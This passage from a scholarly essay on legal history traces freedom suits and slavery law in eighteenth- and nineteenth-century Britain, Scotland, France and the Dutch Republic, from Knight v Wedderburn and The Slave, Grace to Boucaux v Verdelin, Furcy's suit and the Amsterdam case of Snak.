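Within eight days of the judgment, newspapers had printed incompatible accounts of it. The *Manchester Mercury* reported that every slave brought into the country "ought to be free", but that an owner could bring trover against anyone who took the slave into his service. This makes little sense, because trover lay only for property. The *London Chronicle* reported only that Somerset's status as a slave did not authorise his master to transport him out of the kingdom. Van Cleve considers these short reports too unreliable to show what Mansfield said, but they show how differently people could read the case. British courts continued to choose between these readings for the next fifty-five years.

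### Knight v Wedderburn (1778)

Scotland kept its own law and courts after it united with England in 1707, so Mansfield's ruling was not binding there. The Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, had declared in 1687 that there were no slaves in Scotland. That case concerned a child acrobat who had run away from a travelling showman, and few people seem to have remembered it. As late as 1772, a Bengali woman named Bell, whom an East India Company merchant had brought to Fife, was sent from Perth to Virginia as a "slave for life" after being charged with infanticide.

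Two men sought a ruling from the Court of Session before Joseph Knight did. According to the National Records of Scotland's *Slavery, freedom or perpetual servitude?*, James Montgomery, whose case reached the court in 1756, died in the Edinburgh jail before the judges could decide it. David Spens sued his master for wrongful arrest in 1769 and went free by default when the master died.

John Wedderburn had bought Knight in Jamaica and brought him to Perthshire in 1769 as a household servant. Knight learned to read and write, was baptised and married Annie Thomson, a fellow servant. Wedderburn had dismissed Thomson when he discovered she was pregnant, and he refused to take her back or give the couple a house. Knight left, and Wedderburn had him arrested. In 1774 the justices of the peace at Perth found for Wedderburn, but Knight appealed to the sheriff's court and won. Its judges held that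 "the state of slavery is not recognised by the laws of this kingdom", that the Jamaican regulations on slaves did not extend to Scotland, and that Wedderburn had no claim to perpetual service.

Wedderburn then took the case to the Court of Session, where he used the strategy that Dunning had tried for Steuart. He distinguished slavery from perpetual servitude and argued that even if Scots law did not recognise Knight as a slave, Knight still owed him service for life, much as an indentured servant or an apprentice owed it for a term. The Oxford African American Studies Center's *Joseph Knight* adds that Wedderburn relied on Parliament's approval of the slave trade, argued that a mere change of place altered nothing, and claimed a right to send Knight back. Wedderburn's advocate also listed the favours his client had done Knight, including paying for his wedding and letting him learn to read,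 even though Wedderburn's side complained that reading had given Knight the idea of leaving.

Knight's memorial, a written pleading of forty pages, described his life and the miseries of colonial slavery. It also gave evidence that African chiefs enslaved people as a judicial punishment. His counsel argued that the wrong was the same whether slavers had trapped him as a child or bought him from his parents, and that Jamaican law did not distinguish between the two. They added that many nations had allowed slavery, but that this did not justify it, since the laws of various nations had also permitted child murder.

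The court ruled for Knight on 15 January 1778, the date on the plaque described in The Edinburgh Reporter's *Eighteenth century case of Knight v Wedderburn commemorated at Court of Session* (2022). By eight votes to four, the judges held that the power Wedderburn had assumed under Jamaican law, "being unjust, could not be supported in this country to any extent". They held that Wedderburn had no right to Knight's service "for any space of time" or to send him abroad without his consent. They added that a Scottish act of 1701, roughly the counterpart of English habeas corpus legislation, protected Knight from removal.

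This ruling went further than Mansfield's, which had left open whether Somerset still owed service in England. The Scottish judges rejected a master's claim to that kind of service, even though he did not call it slavery.

The Scottish court also reasoned differently from Mansfield. He asked whether any positive law of England granted the master's power, while the Scottish court called the Jamaican power unjust and refused to support it on that ground. On the Scottish reasoning, even the clearest Jamaican statute would not have helped Wedderburn. It is less certain how the court would have treated a clear Scottish statute. Scottish colliers and salt workers were then bound to their workplaces for life, under an act of 1606 and the practice that grew up around it, and the last of them were not freed until 1799. Scots law therefore tolerated lifelong bondage where a domestic statute supported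 it, which is close to what one would expect under the express-authority rule.

The judges also disagreed more than the vote suggests. The WEA Lothian Women's Forum reports that all twelve denied that Wedderburn could send Knight to Jamaica against his will, but three thought Wedderburn was entitled to Knight's unpaid service for life. Lord Auchinleck said that Knight was "our brother" and that slavery was unchristian. Lord Kames said that the judges sat to enforce right and not wrong. National Records of Scotland cautions that the judges' reasons varied widely, so the word "unjust" cannot safely be attributed to a shared theory. Still, the court did reject lifelong service, so a Scottish master after 1778 could not claim that the question was open, as an English master could.

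### R v Inhabitants of Thames Ditton (1785)

Charlotte Howe came to England as the slave of a Captain Howe. After he died, she asked the parish of Thames Ditton, in Surrey, for poor relief. Under the English Poor Laws, a parish had to support only people who had a legal "settlement" there. A servant could gain one by being hired for a year and serving it out, so the King's Bench had to decide whether her time in the captain's household counted. The court held that it did not, because nobody had hired her. According to Kaufmann, Mansfield explained that the legislators who made the Poor Laws had never thought of slaves.

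During counsel's arguments, Mansfield said that Somerset's case, which he had decided thirteen years earlier, "only determined that a Master cannot by force carry his Slave out of England", according to a manuscript report that Van Cleve brought to light. The printed report records much the same statement. Mansfield explained the limit by analogy to villeinage, under which even a lord could not force his villein to leave the kingdom.

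Van Cleve takes Howe's case as proof that Mansfield meant only to protect slaves from being removed from England, not to free them. The lawyers on both sides accepted that Howe had been either a slave or an involuntary servant while she lived in England, which they could hardly have done if they thought Somerset's case had freed her. Van Cleve also cites private remarks that Mansfield made in 1779 to Thomas Hutchinson, the exiled governor of Massachusetts. Van Cleve suggests that Mansfield may have thought a master in England could treat a slave no worse than the law allowed a lord to treat a villein.

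Mansfield's comment on Somerset's case is very strong evidence of his own opinion but weaker evidence of the law, because he made it during argument and neither side had any reason to dispute it. Lawyers had discounted Lord Northington's much broader statement in Shanley v Harvey for the same reason. The comparison with villeins also proves less than it seems to. Mansfield used villeinage to show something a master could not do. He didn't say that the law of villeinage gave a master any power over Howe, and in 1772 he had rejected villeinage as a legal basis for slavery.

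The result was harsh for Howe, who had been enslaved. No English statute had made her a slave, yet she could not claim what the law gave to servants, because no one had hired her as one. Mansfield could have read the statute's word "hired" to cover work that she had no choice about, but he kept to its literal meaning.

### Slaveholding in Britain after 1772

Some officials had taken a more generous view of the 1772 judgment. In 1774 the radical politician John Wilkes, sitting as a magistrate, discharged a Black man held as a slave and advised him to sue his former master for fourteen years' wages. Mansfield had worried from the bench about such claims, and Wilkes would not have recommended one if he thought the man had owed his master unpaid labour.

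Other cases went the opposite way. Kaufmann records that in 1799 John Hamlet was refused habeas corpus and returned to his master, a Jamaica trader called Matthias Dobinson. In 1812 the King's Bench refused the writ for ten Black crewmen on a Portuguese merchant ship at Truro, in Cornwall. Some masters also continued to force Black servants out of England, the one thing Mansfield had plainly forbidden. A Bristol newspaper reported in 1792 that a local man had sold his long-serving Black servant and that she had been shipped to Jamaica.

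The Bristol sale shows that people broke the law, or at least that nobody was enforcing it, but a kidnapping is not evidence of a right to kidnap. The refusals of habeas corpus are stronger evidence of the law because courts made them. Hamlet's return to Dobinson is consistent with the narrow reading of Somerset's case. The Truro refusal is harder to interpret because the men were on a foreign vessel and the judges may have been reluctant to interfere with its crew.

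English courts also continued to treat enslaved people as property in commercial disputes. In Gregson v Gilbert (1783), the owners of the slave ship Zong claimed on their insurance for 132 people whom the crew had thrown overboard. A jury found for the owners. Mansfield remarked that the jurors had no doubt, "though it shocks one very much", that the case was the same as if horses had been thrown overboard. The King's Bench ordered a new trial, but no record of one survives. Granville Sharp thought the crew should have been tried for murder. In 1788 Parliament limited insurance on slaves to a few causes of loss, such as piracy, fire and insurrection.

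This dispute, like those over the slave sales that Mansfield had been willing to enforce, was about money, and no one was asking an English court to hold a living person in England. But the contrast with Somerset's case is uncomfortable, because the 1772 principle did nothing for the people on the ship.

### Forbes v Cochrane (1824)

The next important ruling involved a British warship and a cotton plantation in Spanish Florida. The plantation, San Pablo, had about a hundred enslaved people and belonged to John Forbes, a British merchant who had lived in Spanish Florida for nearly thirty years. In early 1815 Britain was at war with the United States but at peace with Spain. British forces, with a naval squadron under Rear-Admiral Sir George Cockburn, had occupied Cumberland Island, off Georgia. The year before, Cockburn's superior, Vice-Admiral Sir Alexander Cochrane, had issued a proclamation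 inviting anyone who wished to leave the United States to board British ships and either join the British forces or go as free settlers to a British colony.

On the night of 23 February 1815 a large group fled San Pablo. The next day thirty-eight of them were aboard the Terror, one of Cockburn's ships, whose officers had entered them on its books as refugees. Forbes asked for them back. Cockburn let him go aboard and try to persuade them to return, but they refused, and Cockburn would not order them off the ship. On Cochrane's instructions, Cockburn had them taken to Bermuda.

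Forbes sued both admirals, and a London jury awarded him £3,800, or £100 for each person, subject to the judges' opinion on the law. The report in vLex's *Forbes v Cochrane and Cockburn* calls the suit an action of trover, but the claims it lists are for enticing away Forbes's "slaves or servants" and for harbouring and detaining them. These are claims for lost service, which Holt had left open to masters. Forbes was therefore not asking the court to treat these people as goods, but he still lost.

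He might have argued that the proclamation had lured them away, and one copy had turned up on Amelia Island, about thirty miles from San Pablo. But the proclamation was addressed to people in the United States, and Cockburn had not ordered any copies distributed that far south.

All three judges ruled against Forbes, but not for the same reason. Justice Bayley said Forbes had to show that the officers had acted in bad faith, a rule that would protect a well-meaning officer whatever the status of the people he sheltered. Justice Holroyd and Justice Best also considered the law of slavery. They held that a British warship outside another country's waters was like an island governed by English law, and that the officers had no duty to force anyone off it or to let Forbes do so.

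Holroyd called slavery "a law in invitum", meaning a law that binds people against their will. He reasoned that such a law applies only in the place that makes it, so a master's right ends once the slave has left that place, escaped his power and come under the protection of another state. Someone who merely receives the fugitive, without doing anything wrongful, owes the master nothing. In Best's blunter words, once the fugitives set foot on the ship, "those persons who before had been slaves were free".

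The fugitives had told Forbes that they were free because they had come to an island in British possession. Holroyd's judgment suggests that being aboard ship was a stronger basis for their freedom. He said that a conquered country keeps its old law until the King in Council changes it, so Georgia's slave law might have survived the British occupation of Cumberland Island. The people on the Terror were under English law whatever law applied ashore.

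In Forbes v Cochrane, two judges relied on Alleyne's argument to Mansfield that slavery was merely a local relation. The case also extended the protection to people who had never been in England and whose owner had held them lawfully under a friendly power. Holroyd and Best may have thought they were saying the same thing, but a right that no longer applies in a place is different from a right that has ended, and that difference decided the next case.

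### The Slave, Grace (1827)

In 1822 a Mrs Allan of Antigua took an enslaved woman, Grace James, with her to England. They went back to Antigua together in 1823. Auchmuty, in *The Slave, Grace (1827)*, writes that James returned voluntarily and lived there as a free woman until she offended Mrs Allan over something trivial. She was then publicly flogged and learned that the family still regarded her as a slave. Kaufmann, who calls her Grace Jones, says that Mrs Allan took her back against her will. The difference matters because a forced removal would have violated Somerset's case even on its narrowest reading.

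Parliament had abolished the slave trade in 1807, so customs officers could seize people who had been imported illegally. In 1825 an officer in Antigua seized James as forfeited to the Crown, on the theory that Mrs Allan had illegally imported her two years earlier. Ganz (2025) describes James as giving herself up to the officers as contraband. This was a strange route to court, because she was in effect asking to be treated as smuggled goods in order to prove that she was not property.

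Mr Allan claimed her back, and the Vice-Admiralty Court in Antigua ordered her return to him. The Crown appealed to the High Court of Admiralty in London, where Lord Stowell held that a person who had become free in England did not stay free on returning to a colony with slavery.

Stowell accepted that James had been free in England, in the sense that no one could have used a slave owner's powers against her there. But he held that she was free only because no English law supported her owner's power, and that her stay suspended that power without ending it. Nobody had formally freed her, and an English court could not change the law of Antigua. When she landed there, Antiguan law applied to her again, and it still classed her as a slave. This return of slave status is now called reattachment, and American courts soon debated it in cases about people who had lived in free states.

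The obvious objection is that a status cannot revive once it has ended. If James left England as a free British subject, something must have happened in Antigua to make her a slave, but she had only landed there. Nobody had captured her in war or bought her, and she had not sold herself. Forbes v Cochrane supported the objection, because Best had said that the people on the Terror were free, without adding that they would be slaves again if they returned to Florida. The positive-law principle seemed to support it too, since it should have required the Allans to produce an Antiguan law that enslaved free people who arrived from England.

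Stowell answered by reading Somerset's case narrowly. He said the only question before Mansfield had been whether a master could carry a man out of England in irons, and that Mansfield's remarks on slavery in general went beyond it. He also denied that slavery needed a statute. He argued that custom was a recognised foundation of law, that villeinage itself had no other origin, and that colonial slavery rested on long custom of the same kind.

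Lord Stowell then argued that although English law might refuse to support slavery at home, Parliament and the courts had protected it in the colonies for generations, even after slavery had become odious in England. Given this record, he thought England could not claim that its air had permanently freed a woman who chose to return to Antigua.

Parliament's long support for colonial slavery shows that slavery was lawful in Antigua, which rebuts the claim that English principles should have freed James wherever she went. But someone could accept this and still deny that James was a slave. None of the statutes behind that support dealt with a person who had lived in England as free and then returned.

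According to the report in the New-Brunswick Royal Gazette, a colonial newspaper, Stowell said that in the absence of any law on the subject, those who claimed freedom for James had to show that freedom was customary. He thus assumed that she was a slave unless someone proved otherwise. Hargrave and Wallace had argued about this assumption in 1772, and Stowell took Wallace's side for the colonies while leaving Hargrave's victory intact in England.

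Even so, Stowell's result does not distort Mansfield's judgment. Mansfield had chosen a ground that left colonial law alone, and if slavery depends on the law of each place, it is natural to ask only how Antigua's law treated James once she was there. The weak point is Stowell's answer, because under the express-authority rule the law's silence should have counted in her favour, and he counted it against her.

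James did not go back to the Allans. By the time the case returned for the court to settle the remedy, Sir Christopher Robinson, who had argued her side before Stowell as King's Advocate, had succeeded him as judge. Auchmuty reports that Robinson refused to restore her and instead awarded damages to Mrs Allan, so the owner's right survived only as a claim for money.

The ruling also did little to win the planters public support. Ganz shows that newspapers mocked Stowell's reasoning in satirical editorials that undermined the legitimacy of slavery, and Auchmuty credits the case with mobilising women in the anti-slavery movement. In 1833 Parliament passed an act abolishing slavery in most of the colonies, including Antigua, which removed the local law under which James's slave status could be restored.

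## France: Boucaux v Verdelin and the maxim that there are no slaves in France

In Grace James's case Lord Stowell said that those who claimed freedom for her had to show that freedom was customary. French lawyers had been offering that kind of proof for almost ninety years, relying on the maxim *nul n'est esclave en France* (nobody is a slave in France) and a longer version that said French soil frees any slave who touches it. In *There Are No Slaves in France*, the historian Sue Peabody (1996) calls this the "Freedom Principle" and shows that people of African descent often won their freedom by invoking it. From 1716 the Crown legislated exceptions to it, and a person's chance of going free came to depend on whether the regional court had accepted those laws.

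### Where the maxim came from

In a talk at La Rochelle, Jean (2020) derived the maxim from an edict of 3 July 1315, in which Louis X declared that by the law of nature everyone should be born free, and that servants throughout the kingdom should be brought to freedom. But the edict concerned serfs on the king's own lands, not foreigners who arrived as slaves, so it is weak evidence of a rule about French soil.

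The custom of Toulouse is much closer to the later rule. In 1402 four slaves fled there from Perpignan, which then belonged to the Crown of Aragon, and their masters pursued them. The city council held that under the custom of Toulouse any slave who set foot in the city's outskirts was free. In 1571 a Norman merchant landed at Bordeaux with a cargo of slaves and tried to sell them. The authorities arrested him and freed the captives. In 1691 the colonial minister reported to the king that officials had applied the maxim and had made a ship's captain compensate the owners of the slaves he had carried to France.

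Jurists stated the custom as a general rule. Antoine Loisel, in a collection of customary rules published in 1607, wrote that everyone in the kingdom is free, and that a slave who reaches its borders and accepts baptism gains his freedom. Later in the century, English slave owners worried about a similar belief that baptism freed slaves.

Custom was an ordinary source of law in France before the Revolution, so a maxim of this kind could bind a court without a royal statute. But a lawyer who relied on it had to persuade the judges that it was a custom, and he had only a few rulings spread over three centuries. A reviewer of *There are no Slaves in France* reports Peabody's view that the lawyers were drawing on a "national myth of liberty", and adds that the myth had no basis in reality. The reviewer is right that France had not always been a land of free people, since Henry II was still freeing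 serfs in 1556. But the criticism is too harsh on the maxim itself, because the council at Toulouse and the authorities at Bordeaux did free the people in front of them.

The maxim also applied only within France itself. Louis XIV's edict of March 1685, usually called the Code Noir, regulated slavery in the colonies in sixty articles. A judge in Paris could therefore free a man under the maxim without questioning Caribbean planters' title to their slaves.

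### The Edict of October 1716

Planters who wanted to bring enslaved servants to France knew that the maxim put their ownership at risk. In October 1716, the regency government of Louis XV tried to remove that risk with the *Edit du Roy, concernant les esclaves negres des colonies*. According to its preamble, colonists wanted to send slaves to France for religious instruction and to learn a trade, but feared that the slaves would claim to be free on arrival. By giving this reason, the Crown came close to admitting that the claim was valid without new legislation.

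An owner who wanted protection had to take three steps:

1. Obtain a permit from the governor or commander of the colony, with the owner's name and each slave's name, age and description.
2. Register the permit at the court where he lived before he sailed.
3. Register it again at the admiralty office of the port where he landed, within eight days of arrival.

If the master did all this, article 5 provided that the slave could not claim freedom on the ground that he had entered the kingdom, and had to go back whenever the master chose. If the master skipped any of the formalities, the same article freed the slave and barred anyone from reclaiming him. Slaves who escaped to France on their own did not become free, and royal officers had to help owners catch them.

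The edict also barred owners from selling or exchanging their slaves in France, and barred the owners' creditors from seizing them. An owner could keep whatever a slave earned but had to feed and maintain him. A slave could marry only with the master's consent, which made the slave free. Planters who sold their estates and settled in France had a year to send their slaves back, after which the slaves went free. But a slave could bring a civil suit only under his master's authority.

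This is close to the limited right to service that John Dunning asked English judges to recognise in 1772. The French Crown enacted it, and the closing lines of the edict expressly overrode any contrary laws and "Usages". That is about as plain as a grant under the express-authority rule can be. Redwood (2024) argues in *A Brutal Anomaly* that French and British colonial law was abnormal for its time because it gave slaveholders unfettered ownership. The ban on sales suggests that the Crown was unwilling to bring such ownership into France itself.

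### Registration by the parlements

A royal law did not take effect everywhere at once. The king sent each new law to the regional high courts, called parlements, which were courts of appeal, not elected legislatures. The judges compared it with existing law and, if they accepted it, entered it in their registers and publicised it. The parlement at Dijon registered the 1716 edict on 7 December of that year and had it read at a public hearing three days later. It also sent copies to the lower courts in its region, whose law officers had fifteen days to report that they had complied. If a parlement had not registered a law, the law lacked official publicity in that region, and the courts there could refuse to hear cases that depended on it.

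The parlement of Paris, whose jurisdiction covered nearly a third of the kingdom, did not register the edict. This mattered even more because the Admiralty Court of France, which sat in Paris and heard appeals from provincial admiralty courts, did not recognise royal orders that the Paris parlement had not registered. An owner could therefore complete every formality and be fully protected in Dijon but not protected at all in Paris.

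Joly de Fleury, the Crown's own advocate general at the parlement, and Pierre Lemerre, a lawyer there for the clergy, left reasons for the refusal. They relied on Henry II's edict of 1556, which had freed the serfs because earlier kings could not tolerate subjects in a servile condition. They added that men are equal by natural law and that a being made in God's image could not live like a beast under other men's control.

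Peabody thinks the refusal was probably also part of a wider contest with the Crown. The parlement was defending the Jansenists, a dissident Catholic movement, against royal enforcement of a papal bull that condemned them, and it presented itself as the guardian of French liberties in both disputes. The two explanations are compatible, but the political one helps explain why the same court later registered a law openly hostile to Black people.

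### Boucaux v Verdelin (1738)

Jean Boucaux was the son of two people enslaved by the governor of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. After the governor died, his widow married Bernard Verdelin, a sergeant in the king's army. The couple went to Saint-Domingue in 1726 to settle the estate with the children of her first marriage, and in December 1728 they returned to France with Boucaux and another slave. Boucaux cooked for them for nine years. He then married a Frenchwoman without asking Verdelin, who turned against him. In June 1738 Verdelin had Boucaux locked up in Paris because he feared Boucaux would run away.

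Boucaux petitioned the Admiralty Court that same month. The judges ordered Verdelin to answer and, according to *The Development of Personal Liberty*, placed Boucaux "under the keeping of the King" in the meantime.

Boucaux's lawyer, Mallet, argued mainly that slavery did not exist in France and that Boucaux had become free when he landed. He supported this with a long historical brief designed to prove that the maxim had the force of custom. The king's own prosecutor at the court, Le Clerc du Brillet, helped him with the brief, so a royal officer was arguing against the effect of a royal edict. As a fallback, Mallet argued that even if the court took account of the unregistered edict of 1716, Verdelin had neglected its formalities, and article 5 itself made Boucaux free.

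The edict was also Verdelin's best hope. Under article 5, arrival in France did not free a slave. Article 7 forbade the marriage, and under article 12 Boucaux arguably could not have sued without his master's authority. But to win, Verdelin needed the court to treat the edict as law in Paris without enforcing the second half of article 5, which counted against him because of the missing paperwork.

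The court ruled for Boucaux in two decisions, on 29 August and 10 September 1738. It declared him free and ordered the Verdelins to pay him 4,200 livres for damages, costs and nine years of back wages.

The judges gave no reasons, as was usual in French courts of the period. They may have accepted the maxim as binding custom, or they may have applied the edict's own penalty for missed formalities. The award of wages is consistent with both explanations, because under either one Boucaux would have been free for nearly all of the nine years. The Admiralty Court's general practice of ignoring unregistered laws makes it somewhat more likely that the judges relied on the maxim. If they relied on the edict, the case is much less important, since it would show only that an owner had failed to follow its formalities.

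The judgment gave Boucaux more than Somerset received in 1772, because the Paris court treated him as a worker whose employer had not paid him.

### The Declaration of December 1738

The Crown responded about three months later. In the preamble to the *Declaration du Roy, concernant les negres esclaves des colonies* of 15 December 1738, it complained that owners had brought over large numbers of slaves, taught them no useful trade and seldom sent them back. It added that most of the slaves picked up habits and "a spirit of independence" in France. The new law kept the permits and registrations of 1716 but changed most of the terms on which a slave could become free.

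| Point | Edict of 1716 | Declaration of 1738 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner skips the formalities | The slave goes free | The Crown confiscates the slave for its own works in the colonies |
| Length of stay | No fixed limit for an owner who remains a colonist | Three years to learn a trade, or the length of an officer's leave |
| Owner settles in France | He must send slaves back within a year of selling his estate, or they go free | He may keep no slaves in his house, and the Crown confiscates any he keeps |
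| Marriage | Allowed with the master's consent, which frees the slave | Forbidden even with consent |
| Freeing a slave in France | By will or otherwise | Only by will, and only if the owner dies within the permitted stay |

An owner also had to pay 1,000 livres for each slave he kept too long, and he had to promise this before he could get a permit.

Under the edict, a slave became free if his owner neglected the required formalities. The declaration instead had such slaves confiscated for the king and sent to the colonies. Under that rule, Mallet's fallback argument would have had Boucaux deported.

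The parlement of Bordeaux registered the declaration on 17 February 1739. A separate printing of the *Declaration du Roy, concernant les negres esclaves des colonies* records its registration by the parlement of Provence. The Paris parlement again declined to register it. Peabody found that the declaration's effects differed according to whether the local parlement had registered it. The parlement of Rennes had done so, and the admiralty court at Nantes, within its territory, enforced the declaration against at least one person who had sued for freedom, ordering the petitioner's deportation to the West Indies for the king's benefit. In the territory of the Paris parlement, the vast majority of petitioners won.

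### The 154 petitions

Van Polanen (2021) reports in *Snak, Claas and Bastiaan's Struggle for Freedom* that 154 enslaved people in France obtained their freedom in this way between 1730 and 1790, or between two and three a year. Owners themselves freed another 93 in the same period.

These figures are small beside the number of people who might have benefited. Peabody estimates that between 4,000 and 5,000 non-white people, enslaved and free, lived in France over the whole century. Boulle's *Les déclarations parisiennes de non-blancs entre 1738 et 1790* (2017) draws on some 1,400 declarations of non-white people at the Paris admiralty court alone. Neither figure is limited to slaves who could have sued, so neither can give an exact success rate. But to sue, a person had to know about the maxim, reach a court that honoured it and find a lawyer, and most people in servitude probably managed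 none of these.

Lawyers also continued to argue in the alternative, relying on the formalities that the law required of masters as well as on the free-soil principle. In 1770, more than thirty years after Boucaux won, Henrion de Pansey pleaded in Paris for a man named Roc, and the passage that Jean quotes begins with those formalities. A printed brief in Roc's suit against a merchant named Poupet, the *Mémoire pour un negre qui réclame sa liberté* of 1771, opens with a line from the naturalist Buffon about humanity's revulsion at the cruelties of greed.

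### Francisque and the Police des Noirs

Both royal laws applied to "Esclaves Negres", so race had been part of the legislation from the start. In Francisque v Brignon, which came before the parlement of Paris in 1759, the lawyer for Francisque, an enslaved man from India, used this to his client's advantage. He argued that Indians differed from Africans in physical features, history and geography, and that these differences justified freedom for Indians and slavery for Africans.

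The argument made sense as a legal tactic. If the Crown had made an exception for Black slaves, a man who was not Black could claim that the general rule of freedom still applied to him. But making it meant abandoning the maxim as Mallet had presented it in 1738, that French soil freed anyone who stood on it, and it gave courts a reason to refuse later African petitioners.

Officials soon made similar distinctions for their own purposes. In 1762 Poncet de la Grave, the king's prosecutor at the Admiralty Court, warned that a growing non-white population was disfiguring the nation. He also claimed that "every bourgeois and worker has his slave", which is absurd given Peabody's figures.

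In 1777 Louis XVI issued the *Déclaration pour la police des Noirs*, which prohibited non-white people, enslaved or free, from entering France. It also provided that slaves whose masters had brought them to France before the law was issued could not sue for freedom. The Paris parlement, which had refused to register the laws of 1716 and 1738, registered this one. The judges could do so without giving up the maxim, because a law that kept Black people out did not authorise anyone to own them in France. The Crown had avoided the maxim, which protected people who reached French soil, by stopping them from arriving. Peabody notes that even the strongest supporters of freedom in France wanted to be rid of the non-white population, whose presence reminded them of slavery.

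The law did not work well. In a 1783 circular, the government complained that planters were commonly bringing three or four Black servants instead of one, and the Admiralty Court judges went on freeing slaves who sued. The revolutionary government abolished the court in 1790. A law of 16 October 1791, listed in EDHIS's *La Legislation nouvelle*, declared in its title that every man is free in France, and that whatever his colour he has the rights of a citizen if he meets the constitution's requirements. This turned a disputed custom into statute, although slavery continued in the colonies.

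### The burden on the master in France and England

Somerset went free because no English law granted the power his master claimed. In France freedom was the stated custom, and the Crown made exceptions to it by legislation, as the Dutch States General also did in 1776. Both approaches put the burden on the master. But a French master often had a statute that expressly supported him, so the dispute was over whether he had met its conditions and whether it was law in that court.

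The French approach looks stronger because it starts from a positive right to freedom. Yet an exception could defeat that right completely, as the petitioner at Nantes discovered, and the maxim did not settle what a court should do with a clear royal law that it had registered. Joly de Fleury and Lemerre had a possible answer, that slavery was contrary to nature and religion, which resembles the Scottish judges' view in Knight's case that the master's power was unjust. But they used it to keep the law off the register, and no French judge is known to have used it to defeat a law that his own parlement had accepted.

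England's rule was just as open to legislation. Mansfield invited the merchants to apply to Parliament, and if it had passed an act allowing masters to hold slaves in England, no court could have refused to register it. The French custom had a protection that the English principle lacked, since judges in Paris could block the Crown's exceptions and did so for sixty years. That protection depended on the judges' willingness to use it, and the parlements registered the laws in the parts of France where the ports and the slave trade were most important.

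### Furcy's suit, 1817 to 1843

The two countries also came to differ on whether freedom gained on their soil lasted. Furcy was born into slavery on Île Bourbon, the French island in the Indian Ocean now called Réunion. In 1817 he claimed that he had been free from birth. His mother, Madeleine, came from India, and her owner had taken her to France and then to the island before Furcy was born. He argued that if French soil had freed her, she could not have given birth to a slave.

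The colonial courts rejected the claim, but Furcy appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, which sent the case to the Royal Court of Paris for a new hearing. In 1843, twenty-six years after the case began, the Royal Court declared that he had been born free.

Furcy won because his mother had travelled to France before his birth, even though she had gone back to a colony where slavery was lawful. Stowell had ruled against Grace James, who had been in England herself. Under the French rule, being in France ended a person's slave status, while in Stowell's view being in England only suspended it.

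Furcy's case was unusual because few people in his position could have kept a lawsuit going for a quarter of a century. Jérémy Boutier calls it "singular" in the title of his chapter for a volume published by AHJUCAF, an association of French-speaking supreme courts. Furcy won only five years before France abolished slavery in its colonies, so there was little time for the ruling to help anyone else whose mother had once set foot in France.

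## The Dutch Republic: the cases of Snak and Claas and the statute of 1776

From 1716 a French slave owner could rely on a royal law if the local parlement had registered it. The Dutch Republic had no comparable statute for its European provinces until 1776. When an enslaved person reached Amsterdam before then, judges had to choose between a local custom that made everyone in the city free and Roman law, which protected the owner. They faced this choice in two lawsuits in 1735 and 1736, and private notes by several of the judges survive.

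### The custom of Amsterdam

Gerard Rooseboom, Amsterdam's town secretary, compiled a collection of the city's laws, first published in 1644. Its chapter on slavery, numbered 39 in the 1656 edition, states that within the city "all people are free, and none slaves". It adds that slaves who "come into or are brought within" the city are free of their masters' authority. If a master tries to make them serve against their will, they can summon him before the city's court and have it declare them free. Rooseboom copied the chapter from the customs of Antwerp, printed in 1582.

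Leading jurists said much the same about the country as a whole. Hugo Grotius wrote in his introduction to the law of Holland (1631) that people there had counted as free for centuries. In 1649 Simon Groenewegen van der Made wrote that slavery had gradually disappeared through custom and that even the word had become obsolete. His treatise covered laws that had lapsed in Holland and its neighbours, so it was useful to anyone arguing that Roman slave law no longer applied there.

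It is doubtful that the written rule began as official law. In 2023 the Dutch king opened his apology for slavery by quoting it as an official provision of 1644. In *Excuses van de koning*, the legal historian van der Velden (2023) replied that the city's legislation for that year contains no such provision, and that Rooseboom's book was a private compilation which no competent body ever ratified. The chapter is also missing from the 1748 edition of the city's laws, whose editor, Hermanus Noordkerk, had represented one of the runaways in 1735.

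A custom can exist without enactment if people follow it, but the early evidence that they did is mixed. In 1596 a ship with 130 enslaved people arrived at Middelburg, in Zeeland, and the mayor wanted to hand them over to residents who would raise them as Christians. The owner turned to the States General, the assembly of the provinces that governed the Republic's foreign and colonial affairs. According to van der Velden, he got his captives back within two weeks and could do with them as he saw fit.

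Later evidence supports the existence of the custom. Notarial deeds show that it was fairly widely known in seventeenth-century Amsterdam that the city did not allow slavery, according to Ponte (2023), in *‘Leave your master’, an Enslaved Polish man in Amsterdam (1656)*. In 1714 the governor of the Dutch Caribbean colony of Curaçao asked the directors of the West India Company to lock up runaways who had reached Amsterdam until he could have them shipped back. The directors answered that they had no such power, because the runaways became free on arrival. This is good evidence, since the Company traded in slaves and had a strong interest in saying the opposite. The authorities tried instead to stop people from leaving the colonies, and in 1731 the States General told warships not to take runaways aboard.

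### Roman law on runaways

When local law gave no answer, judges in much of continental Europe turned to Roman law as the emperor Justinian had codified it in the sixth century. Under one text in that code, a runaway slave steals himself. A thief gains no title to what he steals, so a slave could not free himself by running away. Roman law let someone who had held a thing in good faith for long enough become its owner, but a thief could not be in good faith, so a runaway remained his master's property however long he stayed away. The law made a rare exception for slaves whose masters had severely abused them, but witnesses in the Amsterdam cases testified that the masters had been kind.

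The Roman jurist Florentinus defines slavery as an institution of the law of nations (the rules the Romans thought common to all peoples) that subjects a person to another's ownership "against nature". *Tekst & Uitleg* prints the passage with a Dutch translation. His definition is close to Mansfield's view that slavery cannot rest on reason alone. But a Roman judge had plenty of law supporting slavery, and a Dutch judge who applied Roman law could rely on the same rules.

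### Snak

In 1733 Nicolaas Pot brought Snak from Curaçao to Amsterdam as his servant, and they lived there for half a year. Several witnesses said that Pot then gave him his freedom. Snak agreed to sail back to Curaçao, believing he was free, but the captain, Steven van Lint, delivered him to someone who sold him to Jan van Schagen, a senior colonial official. On 3 May 1735 Snak hid on van Lint's ship with Claas and Bastiaan, two house slaves of van Schagen's neighbour Paulina Heijer. The owners sent another captain, Maarten Hempel, after them. In October the Aldermen's Court, Amsterdam's city court, allowed Hempel to have Snak and Claas imprisoned. The authorities could not find Bastiaan.

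Amsterdam procedure required anyone who had another person locked up to give a lawful reason, much as habeas corpus required Captain Knowles to do in Somerset's case. Van Schagen's lawyer argued that Snak had stolen himself and that the colonies needed slaves to cultivate them. Snak's lawyer replied that Snak had become free while he lived in Amsterdam with Pot and that someone had then tricked or forced him into returning to Curaçao.

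On 4 November 1735 the aldermen released Snak and declared him free. One of them, Egbert de Vrij Temminck, noted the reasons in a journal that van Polanen used to reconstruct the case. The majority relied mainly on the fact that Snak had lived in the city with his master for half a year and had not come there as a runaway. He was therefore already free when van Schagen bought him, and the purchase gave van Schagen no rights over him.

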